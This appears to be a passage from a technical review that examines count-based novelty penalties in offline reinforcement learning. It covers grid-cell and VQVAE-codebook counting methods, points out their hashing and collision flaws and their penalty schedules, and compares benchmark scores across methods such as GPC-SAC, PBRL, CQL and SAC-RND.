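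where $T$ is the number of training rounds so far. For HalfCheetah, which has six action dimensions, they mostly use five intervals per dimension, or 15,625 action cells. Each interval covers a fifth of a motor's range, so an untried action can differ noticeably from a recorded one in all six motors and still get its full count.

Combining the interval numbers into one integer can also cause collisions. In an example by Shen and Huang, a state in interval $s$ and an action in interval $a$ get the code $2s + a$. State 0 with action 1 has the code 1, and so does state 1 with action −1, which lies below every recorded action. If the first pair has 100 records, the second also gets a count of 100. In the worked example with $\beta = 5$, this would reduce the unseen action's penalty from 5 to 0.5 and leave the target at 8.5.

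Shen and Huang address this by replacing the 2 with a larger number. With 6, state 0 and action 1 collide with state 1 and action −5, an action much further from the data. They argue that the policy will rarely choose such distant actions, but this assumes part of what the penalty is meant to do, which is to keep the policy away from them.

A deeper problem is that Shen and Huang describe the count as the number of times training has selected a state-action pair, and they expect the penalty on actions outside the dataset to fall as training continues. If the policy considers an untried action 10,000 times and each time adds one to the count, the penalty shrinks by a factor of 100, although the agent has learned nothing new about that action. Their proof that the policy never gets worse also assumes that counts grow from one policy to the next. An offline penalty should count only the pairs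 in the dataset.

The exact count matters less because of how the penalty enters training. A table of cells has no gradient for the policy to follow, so the penalty affects only the value network. For each action the policy proposes, the network trains towards its own current value minus the penalty, with a floor at zero. If nothing else changed the value of an unseen action, it would fall to zero whether the action's count was 1 or 100, and the count would determine only how fast. In a real network, training on similar recorded actions pulls the value back up, so the size of the penalty does matter, but less directly than in the target formula.

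The GPC-SAC method averaged 78.5 on 15 locomotion datasets over five runs, compared with about 74 for PBRL, which uses an ensemble of ten networks, and about 69 for CQL. A training round took 48 seconds, compared with 179 for PBRL and 42 for SAC with no penalty. The advantage was largest in three two-dimensional mazes, where GPC-SAC scored 141, 104 and 134 and PBRL scored 87, 71 and 65.

The robot hand has between 24 and 28 action dimensions, so two intervals per dimension would give at least 16 million cells. Shen and Huang list one partition per dimension for these tasks. If this means one interval per dimension, every action falls in the same cell, and the count could not distinguish a recorded action from an untried one. GPC-SAC averaged 105 on three hand datasets, behind PBRL's 120.

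### Counting codebook labels

A learned code can cover many dimensions without a grid. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, which replaces its internal numbers with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. The encoder turns a state-action pair into 64 numbers and splits them into four groups of 16. Each group has its own codebook of 256 entries, so the pair becomes four labels, such as (17, 203, 5, 88), out of about 4.3 billion possible combinations.

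A counting Bloom filter stores the counts. Like the count-min sketch that Tang and colleagues used, it can over-count but never under-count, so a collision can make an untried action look safe.

The codebook can cause the same error before counting starts. It assigns the nearest entry, however far away, so an action unlike anything in the data still gets four valid labels and may get the same count as a common pair. Rezaeifar and colleagues used a reconstruction error as their penalty, which would probably be large for such an action. Chen and colleagues found that their autoencoder's training loss was much higher on random and noisy actions than on recorded ones. But their penalty uses the count, so this test does not show that untried actions get low counts.

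They also tested the counter in grid worlds of 64 and 256 cells with four actions, where it matched the true counts exactly after 10,000 random steps. These worlds have at most 1,024 state-action pairs, and each pair repeats exactly. The test confirms that the filter stores counts correctly, but it does not show whether the codebook groups continuous actions sensibly.

The penalty is $\beta\ln(t)/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is the training step and $n$ is the count. Chen and colleagues want it to be large early in training and smaller later, but $\ln t$ grows with time. If $n$ stays fixed, the penalty doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. It falls only if $n$ grows faster than $(\ln t)^2$, which again requires counts that grow without new data. A logarithm of this kind makes sense in online learning because $t$ is the number of real trials.

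In ordinary training, only the codebook entry nearest to each encoded vector moves towards it, so entries that are never nearest stay unused. Chen and colleagues add fuzzy clustering, which moves every entry by an amount that depends on the inverse square of its distance from the vector. For two entries at distances 1 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Fuzzy clustering raised the share of entries in use from about 60% to nearly 100%.

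On one HalfCheetah dataset collected by an expert, the method learned with four or eight codebooks but failed with one or two. It also failed without the fuzzy clustering, even with eight codebooks. A shortage of codes cannot easily explain that failure, since four codebooks at 60% use still allow over 500 million combinations, so which pairs share a code seems to matter more than how many codes there are.

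Over five runs, the codebook method averaged 83.3 on the 15 locomotion datasets and beat the grid method on 13 of them. In the three mazes it scored 137, 179 and 232, well ahead of the grid method on the two larger ones. On the robot hand it averaged 103, slightly below the grid method's 105 and further below PBRL's 120, so a learned code did not solve the problem of high-dimensional actions there.

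### Was the count responsible?

The table compares average scores on the same 15 locomotion datasets, calculated from the published results for each dataset. SAC-RND appears twice because of the later re-test.

| Method | What sets the penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | No penalty | 9.0 |
| CQL | No novelty measure | 70.2 |
| ReBRAC | Distance from the recorded action | 78.0 |
| GPC-SAC | Grid count | 78.5 |
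| SAC-RND, re-test | RND error | 79.4 |
| SAC-RND, original | RND error | 82.3 |
| EDAC | Ensemble of up to 50 | 82.9 |
| SAC-DRND | RND error and estimated count | 83.1 |
| Codebook method | Count of labels | 83.3 |
| RORL | Ensemble of up to 20 | 85.7 |

The gap between SAC and the other methods is strong evidence that an offline agent needs some protection against unseen actions. The evidence for counting in particular is much weaker. ReBRAC doesn't measure novelty and scores about the same as the grid count. Re-testing SAC-RND changed its average by 2.9 points, which is more than the difference between the original SAC-RND score and the codebook method's. Comparisons with the 2021 autoencoder method are even less reliable because the benchmark's baseline scores have changed since then. For example, CQL averaged 52.3 on 12 locomotion datasets in Rezaeifar and colleagues' comparison and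 61.6 on datasets with the same names in Nikulin and colleagues' comparison.

Some of the scores reported for counting methods do not depend on a count. GPC-SAC scored 31.0 on the random HalfCheetah dataset, the best result in its comparison, with its penalty multiplier set to zero. Plain SAC scored 29.7 on that dataset in the table by Nikulin and colleagues.

The ablation of fuzzy clustering comes closest to isolating the effect of the count, because it changes how the method groups pairs but not the agent or the penalty formula. However, it covers only one dataset, and it shows that bad grouping can ruin training, not that good counts beat a simpler penalty. Shen and Huang varied the number of intervals, the size of the penalty and the actions it applied to, but they did not replace the count with a uniform penalty on all actions outside the data.

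Tuning also makes the comparison harder. SAC-DRND uses a separate penalty size for each dataset, and a team that chooses such sizes by running policies in the simulator uses information that a hospital would not have. Shen and Huang suggest setting $\alpha$ close to the average reward or the midpoint of the reward range, which requires only the dataset. Rezaeifar and colleagues rescaled all rewards to between 0 and 1 and used one pair of penalty sizes for all locomotion datasets, but they too picked the pair with the best results.

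A direct test would keep the agent fixed and replace each count with a yes-or-no answer to whether the data contain the pair. In the worked example, a penalty of 0 for the seen action and 5 for the unseen one would lead to the same choice. The count-based and yes-or-no penalties differ when one action has a single lucky record and another has 10,000 ordinary ones. D4RL's simulated robots respond almost identically each time they repeat an action in the same state, so one record is enough to learn most of its immediate outcome. In hospital records, patients respond differently to the same drug, and an agent that only checks whether an action is in the data would give the action with one lucky record the same penalty as the action with 10,000.
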